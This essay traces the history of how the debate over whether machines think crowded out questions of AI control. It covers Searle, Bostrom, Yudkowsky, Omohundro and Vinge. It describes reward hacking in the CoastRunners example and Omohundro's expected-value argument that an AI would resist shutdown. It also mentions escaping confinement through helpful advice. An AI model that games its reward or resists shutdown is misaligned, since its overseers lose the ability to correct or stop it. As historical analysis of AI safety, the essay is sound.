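The book also contains a clear statement of the control question, in several paragraphs Kurzweil quoted from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski described people letting machines make more and more decisions, until society was too complicated for people to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Minsky had told *Life* nearly the same thing in 1970. Kurzweil rejected Kaczynski's remedy of giving up industrial technology.

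Searle reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books on 8 April 1999 and did not mention this passage. He told readers that in Kurzweil's future there is no conflict between people and machines because everyone will become software. He accepted all of Kurzweil's predictions about computing power for the sake of argument, but called them irrelevant to "the issues that really concern us about human consciousness and cognition". A reader who trusted Searle would have concluded that the success of the machines was not an important subject.

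To show that a computer can succeed without thinking, Searle explained how Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov at chess. Like Samuel's checkers program, Deep Blue looked ahead, scored the positions it could reach and made the move that led to the highest score. But according to IBM, it could examine 200 million positions a second, usually searched moves and replies twelve levels deep, and scored positions on about 8,000 factors.

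Searle concluded that Deep Blue knew nothing about chess, or about anything else. His description also shows how a machine can pursue an objective without experiencing any desire for it. He noted that programmers have to use judgment in designing the scoring function, a step where people can go wrong, and that IBM was very secretive about the details. If the positions were military instead of chess positions, this would be Wiener's war game, and outsiders could not check whether the secret function assigned any value to cities.

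Searle also compared Deep Blue to a steel robot that carries a football and that no human player can tackle. He thought both were irrelevant to human concerns because we learn nothing from either about how people play. But a person in the robot's path would care where it was heading and whether anyone could stop it.

In a letter in The New York Review of Books on 20 May, Kurzweil complained that Searle had attacked a caricature. He said Searle had ignored his main thesis, that people would learn how to build intelligent machines by examining the brain in microscopic detail. He also answered the Chinese room argument much as Searle's critics at Berkeley had, comparing the man in the room to a single neuron in a person who understands English. Searle had written that a computer simulation of a stomach can't digest a pizza, and Kurzweil replied that a properly designed artificial stomach could.

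Searle answered by listing the five claims in the book that had struck him most: that people will download their minds, rebuild their bodies, become immortal, face overwhelming evidence that computers are conscious, and enjoy better sex. Neither man mentioned losing control of the machines. Kurzweil was writing specifically to say what Searle had left out, and he objected that his book did discuss legal issues Searle claimed he had ignored, but he evidently thought the omission of control mattered less. The exchange is good evidence that the question of whether machines can think dominated, but it would be unfair to blame only Searle, since Kurzweil made the same choice.

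The philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed the book in the *New York Times* together with a new one by Moravec and another by Neil Gershenfeld of MIT. McGinn (1999) began *Hello, HAL* with the possibility that machines might take over the world, and asked whether this was an irrational fear or perhaps a way of marketing AI to investors. He treated Moravec's forecast that robots would displace people altogether as entertainment, calling it "good knockabout stuff". He was much harsher about Moravec's account of consciousness, which he called bizarre, confused and incomprehensible.

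McGinn had also called the Chinese room argument "devastating", and Moravec chose to dispute this in a letter to the newspaper. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, estimated that a person following the rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. The review had opened with a machine takeover, but it led to another argument about the Chinese room. Natale and Ballatore's account of controversy would predict this, since each attack on the idea of a thinking machine gave somebody a reason to defend it.

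The reviewers had many other complaints about Kurzweil. According to The Nature Institute's *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?*, Diane Proudfoot wrote in *Science* that his mistakes in history and philosophy gave her little confidence in his predictions. Rob Kling, who studied the social effects of computing, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* that the books skipped many of the problems of depending on "dumb" systems. His main example was the year 2000 problem.

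To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might take 2000 for 1900. A program calculating the age of a loan made in 1999 could subtract 99 from 0 and get minus 99 years. It would be following its instructions exactly, and by 1999 people depended on so many such programs that finding and correcting them all was an enormous job. Newspapers covered the problem heavily that year. It was a failure to foresee and correct what machines would do, but few readers would have connected it with a philosopher's review of a book about spiritual machines.

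### Five reviews compared

The table shows roughly what share of paragraphs in five of these reviews discussed each question. A paragraph that discussed both counts towards both.

| Book | Reviewer | Reviewer's field | Thinking question | Control question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children* | Perrin | English and environmental studies | None | About a quarter |
| *Mind Children* | Leithauser | Poetry and fiction | About a tenth | None |
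| *Mind Children* | Penrose | Mathematics and physics | About half | About a fifth |
| *The Emperor's New Mind* | Maynard Smith | Evolutionary biology | Nearly all | None |
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | Searle | Philosophy | About two-thirds | None |

These figures depend on some debatable choices about what to count. The share of Leithauser's review devoted to whether machines can think would rise to more than a quarter if it included his paragraphs about copying minds into computers. Perrin is counted as discussing control because he described robots that nobody could resist, though he did not discuss how to prevent them.

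Three of the five reviewers ignored control, and two of those three wrote mostly about minds, which fits the competition route. But the three reviews of *Mind Children* don't show one question displacing the other. Leithauser said little about either, while Penrose discussed both at length and moved from one to the other. The reviewers seem to have followed their own interests, and what the public read about *Mind Children* depended a lot on whom the editors had asked. Editors who wanted an expert on thinking machines would naturally have thought of a philosopher of mind.

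### Searle's argument about motives

Searle didn't connect his view of minds with the control question in either the 1980 paper or the 1999 review. He did so in October 2014, when he reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people. His reasoning, in the passages that MIRI quotes, runs as follows:

1. The supposed danger is that superintelligent computers will intentionally set out, on their own, to destroy us.
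2. For this to happen, their malicious motivation would have to be real.
3. Motivation can't be real without consciousness.
4. Computers are not conscious. People only design them to behave as if they had a psychology.
5. Such computers therefore have no motivation, and the prospect of their killing us all by themselves "is not a real danger".

Searle makes the argument from lack of will and adds the philosophy of mind that Samuel had left out. His argument works well against the fear in the first statement. If somebody expects a computer to destroy people out of hatred, it is relevant that computers can't hate anyone.

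But Bostrom did not expect that. He wrote that his definition of superintelligence was noncommittal about conscious experience. In a footnote that named Searle, he added that whether a machine has true intentionality "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book". As MIRI points out, Searle didn't mention either passage. Bostrom was concerned about a machine that becomes very good at planning and treats people as resources or obstacles because its plans score better that way. Searle answered a popular fear about AI instead of the book's argument, as Samuel had done with Wiener.

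Searle could not easily defend his conclusion by arguing that a machine without consciousness would never plan well enough to be dangerous, although MIRI accepts that nobody can completely rule this out. In a passage of the 2014 review that *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022) quotes, Searle asked why appropriate behaviour isn't enough, and answered that for many purposes it is. If a computer can fly aeroplanes and drive cars, he saw no reason to care whether it is conscious. But a computer that can fly an aeroplane without being conscious can also crash it.

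Searle allowed that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human they recognise. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes Searle's view to be that computers, like fire and nuclear reactions, are dangerous only when people misuse them. But fires often burn down houses when nobody is misusing anything, and reactors have melted down even though their operators wanted to avoid it. Searle left out this kind of unintended harm and considered only harm that a machine or a programmer chooses.

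MIRI recounts that in 2012 defective code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. Neither the program nor the people who wrote it had malicious motives. The program did something they had not intended, and it did the damage before they stopped it. The loss did not threaten humanity, but it shows that Searle's conclusion does not follow from the absence of motives.

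Moravec had challenged Searle's assumption about motives fifteen years earlier in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* (Moravec, 1999), where he held that patterns in a machine's memory can count as a belief or a goal. If so, computers do have goals, and Searle's third statement is false. But people who worry about control don't have to win this argument. They can let Searle keep the word "motivation" for conscious beings and say that Deep Blue had a scoring function, since Deep Blue was equally hard to beat under either description.

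Some readers found the inference persuasive, or at least worrying. In 2022 Forumite asked other members of an effective altruism discussion site whether Searle had refuted Bostrom, and suggested that if he had, many of them might be wasting a lot of time and energy on AI. This is one anonymous question, asked long after the period in dispute, but it shows this conditional reasoning affecting somebody's view of what people should work on, which the earlier articles in *Time* and *Fortune* could not show.

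### A boat that did not finish the race

Programs sometimes get credit for a task without doing it, as the housing program does when it deletes complaints. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is a better test of Searle's argument than chess. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, though most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly. Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race.

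The program found a lagoon where it could steer in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. The program still scored about 20 per cent more, on average, than human players.

Searle could still insist that the program never wanted the points, because wanting requires consciousness, and the boat's behaviour doesn't settle that. But even if he is right that computers have no motives, the program didn't race as Clark and Amodei wanted, which counts against the idea that a machine without motives will act as its makers wish. If he is wrong about motives, his reassurance fails anyway, because it depends on that claim.

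The example supports the reply that a system can have an objective without having experiences, since the points explain the circling without reference to feelings. It is much weaker evidence for Bostrom's larger worry, because the program could not affect anything outside the game and its makers could change how it earned points.

### Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent machine the objectives its makers intend, and that such a machine would kill everyone. They use "want" for whatever steers a machine towards an outcome, and do not claim that the machine must have feelings. A reviewer could have objected, as Searle did, that such a machine doesn't really want anything.

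Some of the best-known critical reviews took other approaches. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that the argument relies on AI becoming vastly more capable all at once, before people can learn from weaker systems, and that Yudkowsky and Soares do too little to show that this will happen. Her objection is about control, because people are much safer if they get several chances to correct their mistakes than if they get only one. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, dismissed superintelligence as a fantasy that helps AI companies and distracts from the harm they already do.

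Collier's review does not repeat the pattern of 1999 and 2014, because it would make sense to someone with no opinion about machine consciousness. Becker's review is closer to the association route, in which critics dismiss the danger as science fiction. But Becker dismissed it because he did not expect anyone to build the machine, which is a separate issue from whether machines have minds.

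## How early writers on AI risk dealt with the thinking question

From the late 1970s a few people wrote at length about what capable machines might do, usually for small audiences. One of the earliest was Edward Fredkin, who had run Project MAC at MIT. Pamela McCorduck interviewed him for her history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979). He told her sooner or later there would be "artificial intelligences with independent goals", and that people would find it very hard to keep a machine as a slave if it was a million times smarter than they were. He also imagined two such machines talking so fast that one of them could only answer "things in general" if someone asked what they were discussing.

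The joke makes a serious point about supervision, because even a truthful machine might be unable to explain itself in time. Fredkin assumed that machines would think and went straight on to control, as Darrach had in *Life*. But in 1980 he offered $100,000 for the first program to beat the world chess champion, and Deep Blue's designers collected it in 1997. So although he worried about control, he put his prize money into making machines more capable. This is not quite the competition route, since the prize rewarded skill at chess whether or not the program understood the game.

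### Drexler's machines without minds

K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) was mainly about nanotechnology, building things molecule by molecule. In a chapter on AI, he separated technical AI, which would do engineering, from social AI, which would deal with people and might pass the Turing test. A machine could therefore transform technology without being able to hold a conversation.

The most famous danger he described did not involve intelligence. Tiny machines that copied themselves might spread like pollen and reduce living things to dust within days, a scenario that became known as "gray goo". People can fear this without believing that the machines are conscious, so readers could evidently worry about losing control of something mindless. That counts against the idea that the conditional route was hard to resist.

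In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, gave a frank account of reading Drexler's book. In the 1980s it made him feel calm because it promised a future of abundance. He enjoyed telling friends about it and asked them, as homework, to use nanotechnology to create a vampire. He knew about the dangers and mentioned them at a conference in 1989. Then physicists convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he went back to writing software. When he reread the book more than ten years later, he was dismayed by how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

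Joy is only one reader, but his case shows that a warning can reach the right person and still have no effect. He found the promises more attractive than the warning, and then the technology seemed too distant to matter. The question of whether machines can think played no part in his response. Drexler also started the Foresight Institute in the late 1980s to help society prepare for advanced technologies, mainly nanotechnology.

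### Vinge and the singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards (Vinge, 1993). He called this change the singularity and said it might come from more powerful computers, networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain.

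Vinge's phrase "waking up" suggests consciousness, but his argument is about ability. He noted the long controversy over whether a machine could equal a person, and wrote that if it could, people could almost certainly build more intelligent ones soon afterwards. He therefore treated a positive answer to the thinking question as a condition for the danger, and he cited respected arguments by Penrose and Searle that the danger might never arise.

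Vinge was right to count Penrose's view as an argument against superhuman machines, because Penrose believed that computers could not do everything brains do. But Searle's argument does not rule out such machines, as Penrose had pointed out in 1990. If even Vinge could treat Searle's argument as an obstacle to them, less interested readers probably did too.

Vinge was more careful about control. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over a few years, a prisoner could surely think of helpful advice that would also set him free. Confining a machine is therefore a weak safeguard if people intend to act on its advice. Vinge thought that competition made the singularity impossible to prevent, but that people were free to set the initial conditions and so make some outcomes more likely.

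A slightly different version appeared in *Whole Earth Review* that winter. Vinge's idea spread widely among people already enthusiastic about future technology, but because he also wrote science fiction, everyone else could easily treat the idea as fiction too.

### An argument in a hotel bar

In the autumn of 1998 Joy was sitting with Searle in the bar of a conference hotel when Ray Kurzweil came over. Kurzweil and Searle resumed an argument from a panel that Joy had missed. Kurzweil said technology would improve faster and faster, and people would become robots or merge with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious.

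Searle's reply to that claim was sensible. A person who plans to live on as a robot has good reason to ask whether the robot will be conscious, since otherwise there may be no one to experience that life. But the reply has no bearing on whether robots might displace people.

Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and he was shaken mostly because Kurzweil, an inventor he respected, told him they were near. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to read before publication. The passage that troubled Joy most was Kaczynski's, about dependence on machines. Searle left that passage out of his review of the book a few months later.

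Joy then found a comparison in Moravec's new book, *Robot*. Ten million years ago, sea separated North and South America. When the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined them, placental mammals from the north displaced nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that robot industries in a completely free market would likewise displace people, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. The displacement in South America did not require the northern mammals to hate the marsupials or to be more conscious than them.

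In this case an argument about consciousness led an influential person to write about control. Joy dated his unease to the day of that argument, and without it he might never have seen Kurzweil's book before it came out. His article never tries to settle the thinking question, and his reasons for concern came from Kurzweil's forecast and Kaczynski's passage. The competition route predicts that a conversation like this one would use up attention that might have gone to control, but it drew Joy's attention to control instead.

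*Wired* published Joy's article in its April 2000 issue. The Toronto *Globe and Mail* asked the science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer for a reply and printed it on 16 March, according to Sawyer's *Bill Joy, 15 years on* (2015). Choosing a novelist fits the association route, although a reader's comment suggests that Sawyer agreed with Joy about the dangers of AI. In November the magazine *Brill's Content* put Joy on its list of influential people, according to *Bill Joy's Fears* (Kilty, 2000), a disappointed response to the article.

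Joy's readers may not have learned much about machine objectives. He grouped robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and he worried most that all three could produce things that copy themselves. He proposed that people give up the most dangerous research, which would prevent the control problem but would not help anyone control a machine they had already built.

### Yudkowsky's thermostat

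Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, in 2000. In June 2001 the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in which Yudkowsky (2001) tried to work out how to design an AI that would benefit people and not harm them. He defined friendliness as a set of external behaviours and said that it did not require copying human feelings of friendship.

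Yudkowsky's basic example of goal-directed behaviour was a thermostat. It turns on the heating at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74, and so steers the room towards 73. On a very hot day it may fail, but the room will still be closer to 73 than it would be without it. He thought a more capable system differs in having a model of the world, which it uses to predict the results of its actions and choose those that lead to its goal. He described both systems without mentioning consciousness. He did include qualia, the felt qualities of experience, in his glossary, where he wrote that a program storing red pixels does not see red as people do.

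He drew his long list of frequently asked questions from ones he had often heard on mailing lists, so it shows what his audience cared about. People asked whether AIs would be selfish, whether they would just feed themselves pleasure, and above all whether a minor goal might displace the main one. None of the questions is about whether a machine can be conscious. These people were enthusiasts, and most had presumably already decided that machines could think, but their discussions show that a group could talk about control for years without getting stuck on the Chinese room argument.

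However, Yudkowsky thought most of the questions on the list made sense only if an AI had a human personality. He called this assumption anthropomorphism, and argued that complicated human instincts would no more appear in a program by themselves than pizzas would grow on palm trees. He used the invented pronouns "ve" and "vis" for an AI so that readers wouldn't picture a man or a woman.

Yudkowsky also gave an example of harm without malice, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it converts the solar system into computers to work on it. He thought he had first heard a version of this from Minsky, who had discussed control with *Life* magazine in 1970.

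But Yudkowsky made his case harder to follow by constantly writing about minds. He said that a Friendly AI "isn't a tool" and compared the aim to creating Martin Luther King. A reader who doubted that machines could have minds might well have stopped there, although the argument could have started from the thermostat alone.

### Who was listening in 2001

The first press coverage, McCullagh's *Making HAL Your Pal* (2001), ran on Wired's news site on 19 April, before the final version appeared, and introduced Yudkowsky as a 21-year-old with an unusual pursuit. In a reply included in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (McCullagh and Yudkowsky, 2001), Yudkowsky praised the title and summary but complained that the story covered his history and other people's opinions of him, and never what Friendly AI specifically proposed. This coverage neglected the control question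 for a different reason, which was that Yudkowsky himself made a better story than his theory.

Sympathetic readers also complained about the lack of working code. On a mailing list for people interested in future technology, Tymes (2001), who had once offered to help Yudkowsky with a programming project, sided with an anonymous critic who had written "Call me when you have running code." It is fair to demand running code from someone promising a product, but less fair to demand it from someone warning about a machine that nobody has built, because the running code would be the danger.

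The idea found some support. Drexler endorsed *Creating Friendly AI*, and the Foresight Institute announced the draft on its news page. The same page reported on IBM's research into computers that would manage themselves without human intervention. Such computers raise the question of control, but some reports had asked whether they would have a limited form of self-awareness.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel also endorsed the book, calling it the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in many years. Later he turned against the Singularity Institute's central claim. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he complained that he had found no clear logical argument for it, despite having at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He had to reconstruct one himself from premises about how suddenly an AI would improve and how likely it was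 to be friendly. His doubts were about those premises and did not depend on whether the AI would understand anything.

### Paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its best-known example in a 2003 paper, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". He described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist attempts to change that goal and would turn first the earth, then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

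The example's dull goal gives readers no reason to suspect the machine of resentment or ambition, so they have to look for the danger in the goal itself and the machine's ability to pursue it. Bostrom also answered the old comparison with slaves. He wrote that people are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and feel no wish to be free. Wiener had thought that intelligence and subservience were not completely compatible, but Bostrom thought this depended on which goal people gave the machine.

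In 1998, Bostrom addressed consciousness in one sentence, writing that his definition of superintelligence left open whether it would have any experiences. Sixteen years later, Searle reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as though the danger depended on the answer. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* quotes Bostrom as saying that people should assume a superintelligence could achieve whatever goals it has. Rejecting that assumption would require an argument about what machines can do.

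In a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky (2006) went further and placed all minds, including AIs, among optimisation processes, a category that also includes natural selection. Evolution produces eyes and wings without a mind, so a process can be very good at reaching results even if it experiences nothing. Elsewhere in the chapter he made the point by writing that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that it can find another use for the atoms people are made of.

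### From a goal to self-protection

Bostrom said that his paperclip machine would resist changes to its goal. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, tried to show why almost any capable machine would do the same, and would also try to stop people from switching it off. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. He presented the argument in ten minutes at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, using a robot that plays chess. It goes roughly like this:

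1. The robot has a goal, such as winning games of chess, and chooses the actions most likely to achieve it. It doesn't matter how engineers built it.
2. It compares its options consistently. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste its fuel driving in circles, so a system that can improve itself has a reason to remove such faults.
3. It can predict the effects of its actions on the world, including on itself.
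4. If somebody switches it off, it will win no more games.
5. It will therefore rate any action that lets somebody switch it off as very poor, and will try to prevent this unless its designers have given it a reason not to.

The last step is easier to check with some symbols. Suppose the robot expects to win *G* more games if it keeps running, there is a probability *p* that somebody will switch it off, and preventing this would cost it *c* games. If it does nothing, it can expect to win (1 − *p*)*G* games. If it prevents the switch-off, it can expect *G* − *c*. It does better by resisting whenever

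*pG* > *c*

The robot has 10,000 games ahead of it and a 1 per cent chance of being switched off, and resisting would mean giving up 20 games. It can expect 9,900 wins if it does nothing and 9,980 if it resists, so it has a reason to resist even if it does not fear death or dislike being off. The same reasoning gives it a motive to acquire resources, copy itself and protect its goal from changes, because each would help it win more games.

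*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, says that roboticists often answer nervous onlookers' questions about safety with "We can always unplug it!" But a chess robot that expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, because its chess score doesn't penalize murder. The scoring in Wiener's war game had the same kind of gap.

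There are exceptions, though they involve machines that few people would want to build. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, mentions a machine whose goal is for its own stored goal to have the value zero. That machine would do best by changing its stored goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the case of two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker one may do best to destroy itself and leave everything to the stronger.

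In *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), the Dutch research project Responsible Intelligent Systems raised a more serious objection to the third step, that a program's goals mean nothing outside the space of possibilities it searches. Deep Blue searched chess positions, and none of them contained a power switch. It had no value for *p* and no move that would protect the plug, so the formula didn't apply to it. This is a good answer to Omohundro's remark that his argument covered all the systems at the Memphis conference, but it doesn't answer his claim about more powerful systems that can predict what people will do to them.

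This disagreement is about what a machine can predict and affect, which engineers can investigate. They could also give the robot less reason to resist, for instance by limiting its goal to the present game, so that *G* is never more than one. Deciding whether the robot is conscious would not help with either task.

Omohundro's wording sometimes mixed the question of an AI's goals with the question of whether machines can think. He told the conference that the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", and imagined an AI that felt nauseated by changing its own code. Someone who heard only those phrases could reasonably have asked how a chess program could feel anything.

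Omohundro's early audiences were mostly sympathetic groups. Besides appearing at the conference in Memphis, he gave an interview to the Singularity Institute in 2007 and spoke to a Silicon Valley club in January 2009, according to Self-Aware Systems (2009). Philosophers took up his argument later, largely through Bostrom, and *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) tested it.

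### What these writers blamed

Several of these writers tried to explain why so few people were worried. Joy asked why, given how common robot disasters were in science fiction. He answered that people had grown used to scientific breakthroughs and accepted new ones without question, and that publicising the dangers brought no profit. He also said that in his own work, machines so clearly lacked the ability to "think" that an intelligent machine had always seemed very far in the future.

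Joy meant by that last remark that software was fragile and could do little, although it sounds like the conditional route. He had inferred from this that there was no danger yet, which was true of the software he was writing. He changed his mind when he came to expect far more powerful computers by 2030, without first deciding whether they would be conscious.

Yudkowsky thought people found it too easy to form opinions about AI. He illustrated how deep the habit of imagining other minds as human goes with a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. They told people about an imaginary computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When people retold stories about Uncomp or answered questions about them, they still tended to treat it as if, like a person, it could be in only one place and do only one thing at a time. They made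 this mistake even more often about God, though they firmly said God had no such limits.

This is experimental evidence that people can deny that something is like a human and still picture it as one. It could explain why warnings about badly chosen goals so often turned into stories about rebellion. But it does not show that arguments about thinking machines created the habit, since people did the same with God even though no one had proposed a test of whether God can think.

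Yudkowsky also wrote that, as of January 2006, he could find no major works on AI as a global catastrophic risk. He had been looking for years, so this is strong evidence that little had been written, though Wiener's 1960 article in *Science* already existed. It may be more significant that a specialist did not consider that article a major work on his subject. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* reports that the charity evaluator also began looking into such risks partly because they seemed to be getting little attention.

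Omohundro had expected people to hear his argument and start working on safe designs. Instead, he recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), red-faced audience members shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others told him that his argument was anthropomorphic or insufficiently feminine, that it applied only to evolved systems, only to logic-based systems or only to emotional systems, or that autonomy was a myth.

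The objection about emotional systems is a clear case of the conditional route, and the charge of anthropomorphism may be another. Most of the other objections have little to do with whether machines have minds. Omohundro also gives no numbers, and people remember one angry objector better than many listeners who agreed. But he points out that videos of some of his older lectures are available, so a researcher could get better evidence than memory by counting how often the audience's questions raised minds or feelings.

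None of these explanations involves the public being distracted by the debate over whether machines can think. Joy, Yudkowsky and Omohundro had good reason to look for such a distraction, and Joy had witnessed part of the debate himself. They were well placed to report how people responded to them, but much less able to know why everyone else had never raised the subject. Yudkowsky also had an institute to fund, and it is easier to raise money for a neglected problem than for one that many people already work on.

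Journalists had trouble telling these writers apart. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer begins by admitting that his 2008 conversation with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. This is the association route with a new stereotype, since people who warned about machine goals now sounded like people who hoped to live forever in a computer.

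### The Asilomar panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading AI researchers to consider the long-term future of the field. Its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. One group discussed the pace of progress and human control, another discussed nearer-term problems, and a third discussed ethics and law.

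The panel's interim report, published that August, described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel's members still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable for reducing unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely it was. They also suggested explaining to the public why scientists were fairly comfortable.

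The report's reassurance rested on the panel's doubt that machines would improve so fast or escape control on such a scale, not on Searle's argument or the absence of a will. That is the right kind of reason, whether or not the doubt was justified. But the report also contrasted its members' views with those of futurists and science fiction authors, who by then had written the most about the problem, partly because so few AI researchers had.

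John Markoff reported on the meeting in the *New York Times* in July 2009, under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The scientists had mostly discounted that possibility. Further down, Markoff described what did worry them, including robots that could kill on their own, criminals using AI to imitate people, and computer viruses that nobody could get rid of. This time, readers drawn in by a sensational headline found some practical questions about control.

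Horvitz later found that the newspaper's coverage of AI rose from about that time, but one story is unlikely to have caused all the increase. He told Markoff that the field would have had to make some statement sooner or later, because so many people outside it were already talking about the rise of intelligent machines.

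## Other explanations for the neglect

Early computers were weak, companies had to persuade nervous customers to buy them, and people had been writing stories about robots since before anyone built one. Any of these could have kept the control question out of public discussion, even if there had been no debate about whether machines can think. One way to compare the explanations is to check when control got the least attention, since each predicts a different time.

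| Possible cause | When control should get the least attention |
|---|---|
| Weak machines | When computers disappoint people, especially after failed forecasts |
| Commercial reassurance | While companies are selling computers to nervous customers |
| Competing worries | When unemployment, war or privacy seems more urgent |
| Professional caution | After critics or funders have embarrassed AI researchers |
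| Science fiction | At any time, since stories about robots are older than computers |

### Machines that could do little

In 1964 Samuel predicted in print that within twenty years computers would learn from experience and converse freely with people. He reviewed this prediction in a talk to AI researchers, *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (Samuel, 1983). He had been right about small personal computers, but said he had "completely missed the mark" on AI. He quoted the judgment in the field's handbook that "learning is not noticeable in AI systems".

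Wiener's warning was largely about machines that learn. A program that adjusts its own weights can develop behavior nobody programmed, while an ordinary payroll program only follows the rules in it, including any mistakes. If most computers in 1975 ran programs of the second kind, people who ignored Wiener that year may have done so because the machines available were not the kind he was mainly warning about.

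Histories often describe one AI winter from 1974 to 1980 and another from the late 1980s. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes the first in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in Communications of the ACM. Membership in the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Haigh suspects that a few elite laboratories were hurt most by the loss of military funding, and that their members later shaped how everyone remembered the decade. In another column for the same magazine, he says the real winter began when the 1980s boom in expert systems collapsed, and calls it a two-decade slump.

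A slump beginning in the late 1980s fits the newspaper figures well, since Fast and Horvitz found that coverage of AI fell in the same years. But it can't explain why so few people wrote about control in the 1960s and 1970s, when the field was growing and its leaders were making enormous promises. In 1960 Herbert Simon said that machines would be able to replace people in any organisational role in "much less than 25 years", which gave anyone who believed him good reason to ask what goals those machines would have.

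Some people did ask about control between 1960 and 1970, including Wiener in *Science*, Good in his papers and Minsky in remarks to *Life*. Interest in control therefore seems to have depended on what people expected machines to do soon, and not only on what machines could already do. If so, failed forecasts would have made both the warnings and the promises less credible.

This explanation fits fears about machines cleverer than people better than it fits Wiener's main worry, because a machine doesn't need to be clever to do harm. *Time*'s *The Brain Builders*, a profile of IBM from the mid-1950s, reported that Air Force computers would one day defend North America by tracking enemy planes and "then firing guided missiles to intercept them". People would have to tell such a computer how to recognise an enemy plane, and they would need enough time to stop a mistaken launch. The magazine listed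 the missiles among other impressive uses, between a Navy calculator and weather forecasting.

Businesses also had plenty of trouble with ordinary programs. Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, describes how managers lost faith in computers during the 1960s. In 1968 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that computer projects were in trouble at all but a few exceptional companies. A NATO conference that year made "software crisis" a common phrase. Large programs had a reputation for arriving late, costing too much and containing errors.

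A manager who couldn't get a computer to handle inventory would probably have dismissed the idea that one could take over the world. But a program full of errors also fails to do what its owner wants, so engineers who worked on the software crisis were working on part of the control question, though they had no reason to call it that. Their efforts make the neglect look less complete. However, the complaints Ensmenger reports were mostly about cost, delay and errors, while Wiener's war-game program would have been dangerous even if it worked perfectly.

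### What IBM told its customers

According to Pamela McCorduck's book *Machines Who Think*, IBM deliberately spread the idea that computers do only what people tell them. *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, quotes her account.

IBM let an employee, Alex Bernstein, develop a chess program on its first 704 computer, hoping to show businesspeople that computers could solve difficult problems. But shareholders demanded that its president, Thomas Watson Jr., explain why the company was wasting money on games. Sales executives also worried that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy, so they began a hard-sell campaign that presented the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron". According to McCorduck, Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what people tell it became "a sort of slogan of the backlash".

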